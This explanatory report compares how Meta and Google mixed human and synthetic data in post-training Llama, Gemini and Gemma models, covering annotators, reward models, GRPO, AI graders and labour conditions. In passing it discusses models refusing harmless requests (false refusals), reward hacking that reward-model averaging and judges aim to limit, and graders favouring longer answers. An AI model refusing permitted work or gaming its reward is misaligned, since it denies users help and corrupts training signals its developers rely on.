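For safety, Meta mainly used human-generated data from vendors. Its annotation teams wrote answers to safety prompts according to detailed guidelines, whereas models wrote most of the answers in other areas. Meta found that quality mattered more than quantity, and that the vendors' data could contain errors and inconsistencies, especially for nuanced policies. For example, if a policy allowed general information about a medicine but not personal advice on doses, two careful annotators could easily disagree about which answers were allowed.

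Meta developed AI-assisted annotation tools to support its quality checks, but it does not describe how they worked or how many errors they found. According to the Llama 3.1 model card (Meta, 2024), it also built many classifiers from language models to help select good prompts and answers. Models also generated more adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Specialists in fields such as cybersecurity tested the models, and Meta used their findings to improve its fine-tuning data.

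Meta tracked both how often a model broke the safety policy (the violation rate) and how often it refused a harmless request (the false refusal rate), because a model can avoid every harmful answer by refusing everything. False refusals had also been a problem for Llama 2-Chat. To reduce them, Meta collected borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but should get a helpful answer, such as a request for ways to "steal the spotlight" from a friend who always acts like the main character.

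Meta used a higher share of borderline prompts in the more difficult risk areas. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to reach similar safety, and larger models were better at telling borderline prompts from harmful ones.

Meta also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals, then revised older answers to fit them. Models did some of the rewriting, and people edited the rest. Safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, so Meta needed good data for each one and could rely less on the model's general ability to pick up languages from a few examples.

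In Meta's tests, Llama 3's violation rates compared well with those of competitors, but it sometimes had more false refusals. The tests were internal and Meta didn't name the competitors, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The tests also don't show whether synthetic answers would have worked equally well.

### Images: when an edit was worth the time

Meta was also developing versions of Llama 3 that could understand images and video, though it had not released them when it published its report. Annotators wrote conversations about images, often starting from a model's draft. They also compared pairs of answers and could correct the better one. Meta wanted these corrections because a small factual mistake about an image can ruin an answer, but it made them optional because they left annotators less time for comparisons.

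Models could supply comparisons without a human judge. Meta had a language model add a subtle mistake, such as a wrong object or number, to a good answer, so the original was known to be the better of the two. This produces many examples of known errors, but people are still useful for finding mistakes that no one thought to add. For video, human annotators wrote questions that a viewer could not answer from a single frame.

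### Where models replaced annotators

Llama 3's training relied most on synthetic data where answers could be checked automatically, as in code and much of mathematics, or where human work was impractical, as with long documents. A unit test gives some assurance that a synthetic answer is good, but a document's length explains only why no person wrote the answer.

The usefulness of a check also depends on what it can establish. In tool use, a computer can confirm that a search query runs, but not that searching was sensible or that the model understood the results. In safety, the standard was a policy that people had written and often found hard to apply. Lambert similarly notes in the Manning edition of his textbook that human data remains important at the limits of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. Meta did not publish experiments comparing human and synthetic data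 skill by skill, so its choices may also reflect cost, deadlines and which annotators it could find.

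## What do the early Gemini reports disclose about human data?

Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, five months after Meta released Llama 2. The accompanying report, *Gemini* (2023), describes much the same human work as Meta's reports, with people writing some answers and judging others. Its account of post-training covers the kinds of human data Google used, and sometimes how Google checked them, but not the number of demonstrations or comparisons.

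Google post-trained two variants of Gemini. The Gemini Apps models run its own chatbot, formerly called Bard, and the Gemini API models are for outside developers. Google describes one general procedure for both:

1. Collect prompts that represent real uses, including single questions and longer conversations.
2. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations (SFT).
3. Collect several possible answers to a prompt, have raters give feedback on them, and train a reward model on the feedback.
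4. Use the reward model to train the language model further by reinforcement learning.

The prompts came from vendors, licensed third-party sources and "synthetic approaches", but Google does not give the proportions. It used the prompts to collect demonstrations and feedback, and also directly in reinforcement learning.

Raters compared answers and also gave feedback on single answers. Feedback on a single answer lets a rater mark the dry-air story about stale bread as false, even though that story would win a comparison with an even worse answer. Google agrees with Meta that, for many skills, comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one. It also found that the value of the feedback depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the answers, but it doesn't explain which choices worked best.

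### A demonstration could have several kinds of author

In Google's account, demonstration data could include answers written by human experts and answers generated by a model, some of which people revised or reviewed. If the data included a two-sentence answer about starch and stale bread, a food scientist might have written it from scratch, or a model might have generated it. A rater might have corrected one word of the model's answer, approved it unchanged or never seen it.

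Google didn't publish a total, and a total would therefore not have been comparable with Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations, which annotators wrote and reviewers sometimes corrected. A reader would also need to know how many of Google's answers were first drafted by a person, and how much people changed the rest. Google also doesn't explain what made someone an expert.

### The data flywheel and Meta's rounds

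Google describes reinforcement learning as part of a repeating process. The language model keeps producing new kinds of high-scoring answers, beyond those the reward model was trained on. Google then evaluates the results, collects more data and improves the reward model. It calls the overall system a "data flywheel", in which each round produces material for the next.

Meta had likewise kept collecting comparisons from the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat, but it described this cycle in much more detail than Google does. Meta reported 14 batches of comparisons for Llama 2 and six rounds for Llama 3, and it explained how it mixed old and new data. Google doesn't give the number of cycles, the time between them or the amount of data in each. The caption to its flywheel diagram includes the term "human-AI feedback", which could mean feedback from both people and models, or people's feedback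 on what models wrote.

The training methods also differed, as far as the reports show. For Llama 3, Meta trained on answers selected by rejection sampling and then used DPO. Google went from SFT to reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is closer to the final stage of Llama 2. Google's account of post-training doesn't mention rejection sampling. AlphaCode 2, Google's system for programming contests, used a similar kind of selection while solving problems. One fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro generated many programs, and another helped select the most promising. This is not evidence that Google trained Gemini on the selected answers.

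### What people did for particular skills

Google describes how people tested the model for factual accuracy in more detail than how they helped train it. Annotators checked the facts in each answer by hand, and checked whether answers that should rely on a given source did. Google compared the finished Gemini API Pro with an early version that had no training aimed at factuality.

| Measure | Without factuality training | Finished model | Judged by |
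|---|---|---|---|
| Factually inaccurate answers | 6.7% | 3.8% | people |
| Answers properly supported by the given source | 40.2% | 60.0% | people |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model correctly hedged | 0% | 69.3% | an automatic test |

Google describes the first result as a halving, although the drop is 43%. The gains are still substantial, but Google does not say who wrote the training examples used to achieve them.

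For instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, Google generated synthetic data and edited the answers until they complied. Human raters evaluated the model on harder prompts with up to dozens of instructions. They received a list of the instructions in each prompt and marked whether the answer followed each one. This showed where the model failed, which a single preference comparison would not have done. Gemini Advanced, the chatbot version with the largest model, followed 87.4% of the individual instructions but followed all of them in only 54.1% of its answers. The second figure is roughly what one would expect if a typical prompt contained five instructions and the failures were independent, since 0.874⁵ is about 0.51.

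For languages other than English, people wrote some of the prompts and answers for the API models, and Google automatically translated others from its large set of English demonstrations. It first removed prompts that would not work in translation, such as a request for a poem in iambic pentameter. At least three raters then judged each translated pair, and Google kept the pair only if most of them considered it accurate.

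Meta generally avoided machine-translated training data for Llama 3, partly because translations can sound unnatural. Google's check would not necessarily solve that problem, because an accurate translation can still sound stilted. For the Apps models, Google also adapted English examples to local cultures, for instance changing "president of the United States" to the Japanese for "prime minister of Japan".

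Google treated tool use as a form of programming, in which the model writes code that calls a search engine or another service. An early API model trained on tool-use data answered 70.8% of questions correctly on a test about recent events, compared with 39.2% for an equivalent model without tools. In a separate evaluation of the Apps models, on subjects such as travel planning, raters preferred answers from models with tools 78% of the time, excluding ties. Google does not say who produced the training data, or whether its raters chose or edited the model's messages one at a time, as annotators did for Llama 3.

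For images, Google trained on examples that experts had curated. *Gemini* also gives one of its few measurements of what feedback added to demonstrations. Raters compared two Apps models, one trained with SFT alone and the other with SFT and reinforcement learning. The second scored 0.223 higher on image tasks, with a margin of error of 0.06, on a scale where 1.5 would mean the strongest possible preference in every comparison. The gain is modest but clear, though the result does not show how many human judgements Google needed to achieve it.

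For code, Google says only that it used both human and synthetic approaches to collect demonstrations and feedback.

### Policy text as written principles

Google's fullest account of how people and models shared the work is in its discussion of safety. Google listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and unfounded medical advice, then collected queries likely to provoke them. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the queries, based on failures they had seen. Models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated attacks on Gemini found more.

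People wrote some of the answers to these queries. For others, Google used a procedure "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model revises its own answers to fit a set of written principles. Google put versions of its content policy, which it called "constitutions", into the model's instructions, and the model used them to revise answers and choose among several candidates.

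Suppose a user asks which party deserves to win an election, and the model's draft recommends one. Google might have the model rewrite the draft to follow a principle about staying neutral on sensitive controversies, perhaps by explaining the parties' main positions without endorsing either. Google would then use the rewritten answer as a demonstration in SFT. The principle varied with the type of query, so a question about medicine would get a differently worded one.

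Choosing among several answers resembles rejection sampling, but Google describes a language model using policy text to make the choice, rather than a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The procedure also resembles Meta's context distillation for Llama 2, but Google does not describe a test like Meta's, in which a reward model could reject the new answer.

People still wrote the policy, defined the types of harm, supplied queries and answered some of them. Specialists in different countries identified the topics that mattered there, since the groups most exposed to hate speech differ between Japan and the United States. Google also collected safety comparisons and added them to the general training data for its reward models, whereas Meta had trained a separate reward model for safety. The form of human influence changed, however. A rater who corrects an answer affects one example,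 while a policy expert who rewrites a principle, well or badly, may affect every answer that a model revises under it.

Google acknowledges that this training could make answers harmless but useless, such as a bare statement that a request violates a policy. It illustrates the result it wanted with a request for a website claiming that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote the page. The newer model declined, explained that the evidence contradicts the idea, and advised adding a clear disclaimer if the page was satire. Google calls this answer "safer and more helpful". Many people would agree that it is safer, but calling it more helpful to someone who wanted the page is a judgement based on Google's policy.

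Text-only safety demonstrations were not very effective against harmful queries that combined text with an image, so Google created new demonstrations that included images. For testing, experienced content moderators found images and wrote adversarial questions about them, and more than 1,000 Google employees from 39 countries and regions helped assemble video prompts.

### What Gemma adds

Google also publishes Gemma, a family of smaller models that anyone can download. *Gemma* (2024) introduces models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and describes their training recipe as "inspired by" Gemini's. But these models handled only text, and Google fine-tuned them only on English, while Gemini also learned from images and many other languages. Gemma's training is therefore weak evidence of how Google trained Gemini, except where Google explicitly links the two.

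For SFT, Google used a mixture of human and synthetic prompts and answers. It then collected comparisons from human raters and trained a reward model under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption behind the loss Meta used for its reward models. Google says it did this "similarly to Gemini", a detail missing from the main account of Gemini's post-training.

To choose the final mixture of SFT data, Google trained test models on different mixtures and had each answer prompts kept out of training. A larger model, rather than people, then compared these answers with those of a baseline model, in random order, using rubrics and written principles meant to match human preferences. Google used a similar automatic judge to tune reinforcement learning and limit reward hacking, much as Meta had checked Llama 2-Chat with a separate reward model.

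Google then had people compare the 7-billion-parameter Gemma with a similar model from the French company Mistral on about 1,000 prompts. They preferred Gemma 52.2% of the time and the Mistral model 29.8% of the time, and the rest were ties.

*Gemma 2* (2024) reports that a larger teacher model wrote most of the SFT answers. Some prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Google kept the users' prompts and discarded the chatbots' answers, so the human-written part of these examples came from people who probably did not work for Google.

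Google also had the smaller model, the student, learn from the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary SFT, the student sees only which token comes next in a finished answer. In this kind of distillation, it sees how likely the teacher considers each possible token. For pretraining, *Gemma 2* gives the loss at each position as:

loss = −Σ *P*ₜ(*x*) ln *P*ₛ(*x*)

*P*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's probability for token *x*, *P*ₛ(*x*) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose an answer begins "Bread goes stale because of its", and the teacher gives "starch" a probability of 0.7, "moisture" 0.2 and "age" 0.1. If the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 0.93. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. The student therefore learns that "starch" is the best continuation and that "moisture" is more reasonable than "age".

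In post-training, Google applied distillation to answers that the student model had generated itself. This lets the teacher model correct the student in situations it actually encounters, including midway through a bad answer. Training only on the teacher's finished answers would give the student little training in recovering from its own mistakes.

Google still trained the reward model for Gemma 2 on labelled preference data. The reward model was about ten times as large as the model being trained and focused more on conversations of several turns. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 1,218, compared with 1,206 for Llama 3 70B. A 12-point difference means people would prefer Gemma 2 in about 52% of comparisons. A model whose SFT answers came mostly from another model could therefore compete with Llama 3 on human preference.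 But Google changed several things at once, so the rating doesn't show how much the synthetic answers helped. Google also doesn't name the teacher model or describe the human data used to train it.

*Gemma 2* mentions, in a passage about pretraining, that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5, the successor to the first Gemini models. *Gemini* likewise describes Nano, the smallest first-generation model, as distilled from larger ones. Neither statement shows that a larger model wrote the answers for Gemini's SFT.

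### Meta's figures beside Google's

The difference in disclosure is clearest for Llama 2, since even Meta's report on Llama 3 leaves out most totals.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 27,540 | no total; "small amounts" of human-curated data | no figure |
| Comparisons | 1,418,091 | shares by subject, no total | no figure |
| Vendors | noted that results varied by vendor | noted errors in vendors' safety data | noted that contracts set a minimum level of pay |
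| Instructions to annotators | main criteria, grading scale and entrance tests | grading scale and outline of the tasks | outline of the safety policies and some rating tasks |
| Share of synthetic data | no figure | "the majority" of SFT examples; exact shares of sources for other languages | no figure |

Meta later lost this lead. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), the third edition of an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 in 2024. Training data was one of the areas in which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to the new questions and companies added in 2025. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. It had published no technical report for Llama 4.

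The index awards one point or none for each question. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* assesses Google on Gemini 2.5, and its *Meta Transparency Report* assesses Meta on Llama 4.

| Question | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| How did the company acquire its data? | 0: the words "for example" left the list open | 1: named four methods |
| Where did new human data come from? | 0: declined, with reasons | 0: no information |
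| What instructions did annotators receive? | 0: general practices only | 0: no information |
| Where did synthetic data come from? | 1: named families of models | 0: no information |
| What was the synthetic data for? | 1: stated the purposes | 0: no information |
| How large was the training data? | 0: declined | 1: gave the number of pretraining tokens |

Google describes its post-training data only briefly, mentioning "vetted instruction tuning data" and a multimodal collection with "paired instructions and responses in addition to human preference and tool-use data". This confirms that Google was still using human preferences, but Google does not give amounts or say who wrote the responses. It says more about its synthetic data, which it generated with models from the Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2 families. It used some of this data for safety training, where people still revised answers.

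The scores measure how completely a company answered each question, which can differ from how much a reader learns. Google got no point for its answer about acquiring data, although the answer mentions human preferences. Meta got a point for listing public datasets, web crawling, licensing, and data from its own products, but the list leaves out annotators and synthetic data. Meta also got a point for its answer about the size of its data, but that answer covers pretraining and doesn't give the number of demonstrations or comparisons.

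Google told Stanford CRFM that it withholds the sources of its human data for safety and security reasons, because such details could help attackers manipulate the training data. This is plausible for the names of vendors, since an attacker could seek work with one and submit bad examples. It is much less convincing for totals, since an attacker who knows that Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 still doesn't know how to change any of them. Google also cited competition as a reason for withholding figures on computing power and cost, and this could equally explain why it doesn't disclose the amount of human data.

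European law has since required both companies to publish summaries of their training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists instruction-tuning, reinforcement-learning and human-preference data, and mentions data obtained directly from Google's workforce, but doesn't give the size of any of these. In its summary for Muse Spark, the model that followed Llama 4, Meta (2026) states that models generated "ideal responses" and "golden training datasets". *GPAI Training Transparency*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. It gives Google's a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and Meta's a C and a D+.

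## What is left of the human data when tests and AI graders supply the reward?

Google trained the first Gemini models by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model that had learned from raters' feedback. Google's later models also learn from other rewards, such as unit test results or an AI grader's assessments. These rewards still depend on people, but often to supply the problems or set the grading standards rather than to judge particular answers.

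### Rewards from an automatic check

For Llama 3, Meta used unit tests and known answers to decide which solutions to train on. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the result of such a check is itself the reward. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, one step works like this:

1. Take a problem with a known answer.
2. Have the model write several solutions.
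3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each solution's reward.
5. Make solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25. Each right solution then gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every result is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The difficulty of a problem therefore largely determines its value, as this calculation for eight independent attempts shows:

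| How often the model solves the problem | Chance of getting both right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

For this kind of training, people can supply the problems, reference answers and tests, but they don't have to write out solutions or compare them. Developers can use one reference answer to score any number of attempts, so the amount of text a model trains on is a poor measure of the human work behind it. Once the model nearly always solves a problem, that problem is of little use for training. Developers then need harder problems, which fewer people can write.

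Many of these problems come from people who never worked for a developer, such as exam and textbook writers. Models can write problems and tests too, as Llama 3 did for code. We can't tell which of these sources a company used just from knowing that it trained with a verifiable reward.

### Graders that write out their reasons

For tasks that no program can check, such as explaining why bread goes stale, developers can use a generative reward model. It reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique, and then picks the better answer. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 returned only a number. A generative one might write that the first answer wrongly gives dry air as the cause and that the second is right about starch but too long. It would then pick the second.

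What people supply depends on how the developer builds the grader:

| Source of the reward | What people can supply |
|---|---|
| Known answer or unit test | problems, reference answers, tests |
| Reward model that returns a number | comparisons |
| Generative reward model trained on verdicts | comparisons |
| Generative reward model trained on verdicts and reasons | comparisons and written critiques |
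| Existing model that follows a rubric | scoring criteria |

Developers often train a generative reward model with a verifiable reward, giving it a point when its verdict matches the preference recorded in the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a weakness of this method is that a grader choosing between two answers is right half the time even if it guesses, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem seldom reaches the right answer by chance because there are so many possible answers.

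The grader can also be right for a bad reason. Suppose it chooses the starch explanation because it is longer. Its verdict matches the annotator's, so training rewards both the verdict and the critique, and the grader becomes more likely to favour long answers in general. Unlike a comparison, a written critique contains a reason that could expose the mistake.

### What human critiques added to one grader

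To test how much such critiques help, Li and colleagues used 60,000 preference pairs. People had written critiques for 12,000 of them, and the other 48,000 had only a recorded preference. The method has four main steps:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, turns each human critique into a rubric, a list of points that a good critique of those two answers should cover.
2. A smaller model learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the answers alone. It can then write them for the pairs that have no human critique.
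3. Another model learns to compare a critique with a rubric and mark each point as correct, missing or wrong.
4. The grader writes several critiques and verdicts for each pair, and earns a reward for both.

If *m* points are correct, *u* are missing and *e* are wrong, the critique's score is:

*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose a rubric for the bread answers has four points. A critique that gets two right, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or 0.57. If it had omitted the fourth point instead of misstating it, it would have scored 0.67, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does.

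The grader's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ*q* for a right one, where λ sets how much the critique counts, so a good critique can't make up for a wrong verdict. A critique in the wrong format gets −1. When every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the rewards are all equal and GRPO gets no training signal. The grader then revises one attempt using the rubric and the list of faults, but without seeing which answer is supposed to win.

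Li and colleagues trained two open models this way and compared them with models trained by other methods. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for reward models.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and for similarity to human critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
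| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The benefit of human critiques depended heavily on how the researchers used them. EnGRICH scored about three points higher than training on verdicts alone. The two other methods that used critiques did much worse, and SFT on the critiques lowered the smaller model's score.

The graders' reasons improved as well as their verdicts. With the reward for critiques, 17.1% of the Gemma grader's correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% in a version without that reward. The graders also supplied the reward for training a small Qwen model, which initially followed 84.8% of the prompts on an instruction-following test. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it followed 87.1% with the EnGRICH grader and 83.7% with the grader trained only on verdicts.

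Most of the gain depended on extending the rubrics to pairs that no person had critiqued. When Li and colleagues limited rubric-based training to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the Gemma grader's average fell to 67.4, the same as with verdicts alone. Meta's reward models similarly extend annotators' choices to new answers, but here the models extend the reasons people gave.

The researchers also kept all 60,000 preferences and varied the number of critiques, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000. Benchmark scores and the quality of the critiques improved as the number rose, with gains even when there were few critiques. This is good evidence that the critiques added something the preferences lacked.

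The result is weaker evidence that people had to write the critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, which converted the critiques into rubrics, is far more capable than the graders it helped train, so some of the gain may have come from its own knowledge. None of the six comparison methods has Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics without seeing a human critique, which would separate the two effects. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged the quality of the critiques. Both graders were also small, and a grader as strong as the latest Gemini might have less to learn from the same critiques.

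### Gemini: more reinforcement learning, with human preferences still in use

Showing that Google and Meta now use less human data would require comparable totals for two models, or a clear statement that models had taken over a task from people. Using more computing power for reinforcement learning reduces the human share of training, but it doesn't mean that people are doing less. A company that stops mentioning annotators may just be publishing less about them.

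*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google used the model itself to help control the quality of data for SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Google also gave reinforcement learning more computing power than before and put more emphasis on verifiable rewards and "model-based generative rewards". It doesn't explain whether the model replaced human reviewers or only helped them find bad examples. It also doesn't describe how it trained the generative graders, so they may have learned from human comparisons, written criteria or both.

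Google also trained the model in more varied environments, where it takes several actions or uses tools before it gets a reward. For code, Google put together a diverse set of engineering tasks. Someone has to design such environments and decide what counts as success, but Google doesn't say how much of this work people did.

On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 111 points higher than its predecessor. With gaps this large, people would prefer the newer model in about two out of three comparisons. Google attributes the gains to better data, more computing power, new algorithms and wider capabilities.

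The AI graders can't be credited with any particular share of this improvement. Changes to the architecture had already made the model considerably better by the end of pretraining, and the new models, unlike the 1.5 models, could reason at length before answering. Google published no version of Gemini 2.5 with only one of these changes. The rating shows that people liked the answers more, and in that sense human preference remained the final test.

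Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) still lists human-preference data, and it includes "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. The "critic" is presumably a model, so Google was probably adding AI feedback to human feedback rather than replacing it. The card gives no amounts, so the human part could have grown or shrunk since Gemini 1.0.

People also checked the AI graders used for testing. In automatic safety tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in some areas, such as answers about images. Reviewers read the flagged answers and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. If a similar grader supplied the reward in training, its errors would affect what the model learned unless someone caught them.

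Google's July 2026 training data summary for the European Union points to two further sources of human input. Google trains on users' chats with the Gemini app, subject to its terms and to consent where the law requires it. It also uses private third-party datasets that cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. These could well supply problems with reference answers, but Google describes them only by subject and doesn't say who wrote them. Google used the Gemini 3 family for its synthetic data and may also have used internal models.

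That summary covers several later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for details of the training data. The repeated description shows which kinds of data the family started from, but not what Google added for each new version. It may not apply to Gemini 4 Argon, which has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

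### Gemma: human feedback named in one report and missing from the next

Google's open models show more clearly how the different rewards fit together. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three sources of reward: reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to math problems. Google combined these to improve helpfulness, reasoning and several other abilities while limiting harmful answers.

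The reward models were "weight averaged", meaning that Google trained several and averaged their parameters. An answer that exploits a flaw in one of them is less likely to get a high score from the averaged model. Gemma 3 also used an improved form of BOND, which trains a model to write in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N selection would pick. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2 had the same aim.

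Gemma 3 also learned from a large teacher model. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 89.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 2. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose only from 20.4 to 29.7. Google DeepMind credits its new post-training recipe with much of the improvement in mathematics, but the recipe combined the teacher and all three rewards, so the gain can't be attributed to the known answers alone.

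TranslateGemma, a specialised branch of the family, shows how much an automatic grader can do when its task is narrow. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google aimed for up to 10,000 synthetic translations for each pair of languages. It started with a million passages per pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each passage twice, and MetricX, a model that estimates translation quality, scored both versions. Google used the difference between the scores to find the passages that would benefit most from a much larger search, which produced 128 translations of each. The same kind of score then guided the choice among the 128. MetricX had learned from people's ratings of translations, so human judgement still influenced the selection, although nobody rated these particular sentences.

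The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, July 2026) mentions neither human feedback nor synthetic data in its account of post-training. It describes the approach as similar to Gemma 3's. The one significant difference is that the new models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This suggests that Google kept the reward models trained on human feedback. Google also includes human-preference data in a general list of what it used to post-train Gemma 4, though it uses the same wording for Gemini 3 Pro. The report's omission is therefore not evidence that people did less. NVIDIA, which also distributes Gemma 4, describes the labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

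The later Gemma reports also drop a reference to synthetic data. For the first two generations, *Gemma* and *Gemma 2* describe filters to apply "when using synthetic data". These filters remove personal information, unsafe or toxic answers, duplicates, and examples in which a model misidentifies itself. The reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 list the same filters for post-training data in general. Gemma 3 still learned from a teacher model, so the change in wording doesn't show that Google had stopped using models to produce training signals.

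Kili Technology, which sells data-annotation services, argues that the data explain Gemma 4's large gains. It cites Google's statement that examples of attribution, hedging and refusal made answers more factual without harming other abilities. It adds that people have to decide what appropriate uncertainty looks like. The second point is reasonable, although Llama 3 generated its own refusals to questions it kept getting wrong.

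The first point is much weaker, because *Gemma* made almost the same statement about hedging data in 2024. A practice Google had used since the first generation can't by itself explain the jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The largest model's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 20.8 to 89.2. The new ability to reason before answering is a more likely cause, and better data may have helped train that ability.

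### Llama 4 and Muse Spark: less fine-tuning data, but whose?

Llama 3 went straight from SFT to DPO in each round of post-training. For Llama 4, Meta's April 2025 announcement described light SFT, then online reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from answers it writes during training), then light DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics.

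Meta therefore had Llama models judge the difficulty of its SFT examples and removed more than half of them as too easy. It removed 95% for Behemoth, a much larger model that it previewed at the same time. During reinforcement learning, it also kept filtering out prompts the model had learned to handle easily. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO, in which a model learns very little from a problem it almost always solves.

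Meta documented a cut in Llama 4's fine-tuning data, but not necessarily in its human data. Most of Llama 3's SFT examples were synthetic, and if the same was true of Llama 4, Meta may mainly have discarded model-written answers. It didn't say how many of the discarded examples people had written, or who made the comparisons for the final DPO stage. The smaller SFT set could even have contained a larger share of human work, if people had written more of the difficult prompts.

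For Muse Spark, models generated the "ideal responses" mentioned in Meta's European summary, a job annotators used to do. The summary doesn't show how many people still wrote prompts, set criteria or judged the results. Meta had already moved away from human-written answers with Llama 3, before AI graders and reinforcement learning took on a larger role, so the change was not necessarily new.

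## Who writes and rates the data, and what do they report?

Google and Meta buy human data from vendors, and some vendors hire freelancers or find workers through staffing agencies. A person who rates Gemini's answers may therefore work for an agency that supplies one of Google's vendors. Neither developer publishes much about these people, so most public information comes from journalists, unions, leaked files and the workers.

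### From developer to annotator

Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang co-founded in 2016, has done this kind of work for both Google and Meta. Inc magazine obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a Scale programme for training Google's AI systems. The documents and former contractors' accounts, as summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, give a rough picture of how an order was filled:

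1. The customer sets requirements, such as that everyone on a project must have a certain degree.
2. Scale recruits independent contractors through its own platforms, which include Remotasks and Outlier.
3. An allocations team assigns the contractors to projects.
4. The contractors do the tasks, and managers review and approve their work.
5. Scale removes what it considers spam and delivers the rest to the customer.

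The customer can then reject work that the vendor approved, and Lambert writes that buyers expect to do so more often with early batches.

Expert work can be expensive. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Scale's network includes historians and scientists, and a single annotation could cost as much as $100. Reuters doesn't say how much of that the annotator received. Its sources said Google spent about $150 million at Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Public figures for what Google pays for human data are rare, but these come from unnamed sources and cover only one vendor.

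According to SiliconANGLE (2025), most of Scale's workers are contractors outside the United States, in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, and reportedly earn low wages. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, cites a 2024 report that one crowdwork platform used by Google made workers give up their right to collective legal action.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep vendors' names out of their technical reports. They often give a vendor proprietary data and unreleased products, from which the vendor can tell what they are trying to improve. Google has also cited security as a reason for withholding the sources of its human data. Scale hid customers' names in its project files, but not consistently. TechRepublic reported in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document Practices* that some exposed files still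 had Google's branding.

Turing, a data vendor that competes with Scale, claims on its website that its data for supervised fine-tuning and human feedback brought "new advancements" to Gemini, and lists coding and reasoning among the skills it can improve. This is plausible, but it is a marketing claim, and Turing gives no amounts, dates, or test comparing Gemini with and without its data.

### What GlobalLogic's raters did

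GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, has supplied "generalist raters" to judge Google's search results for years. In 2023 it added a group of "super raters" to work on AI products. These raters, who included writers and teachers, reviewed, edited and rewrote answers from Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

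Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, was one of the first 25 super raters. In *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025), he says he often graded and rewrote AI answers, or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing agencies to find more.

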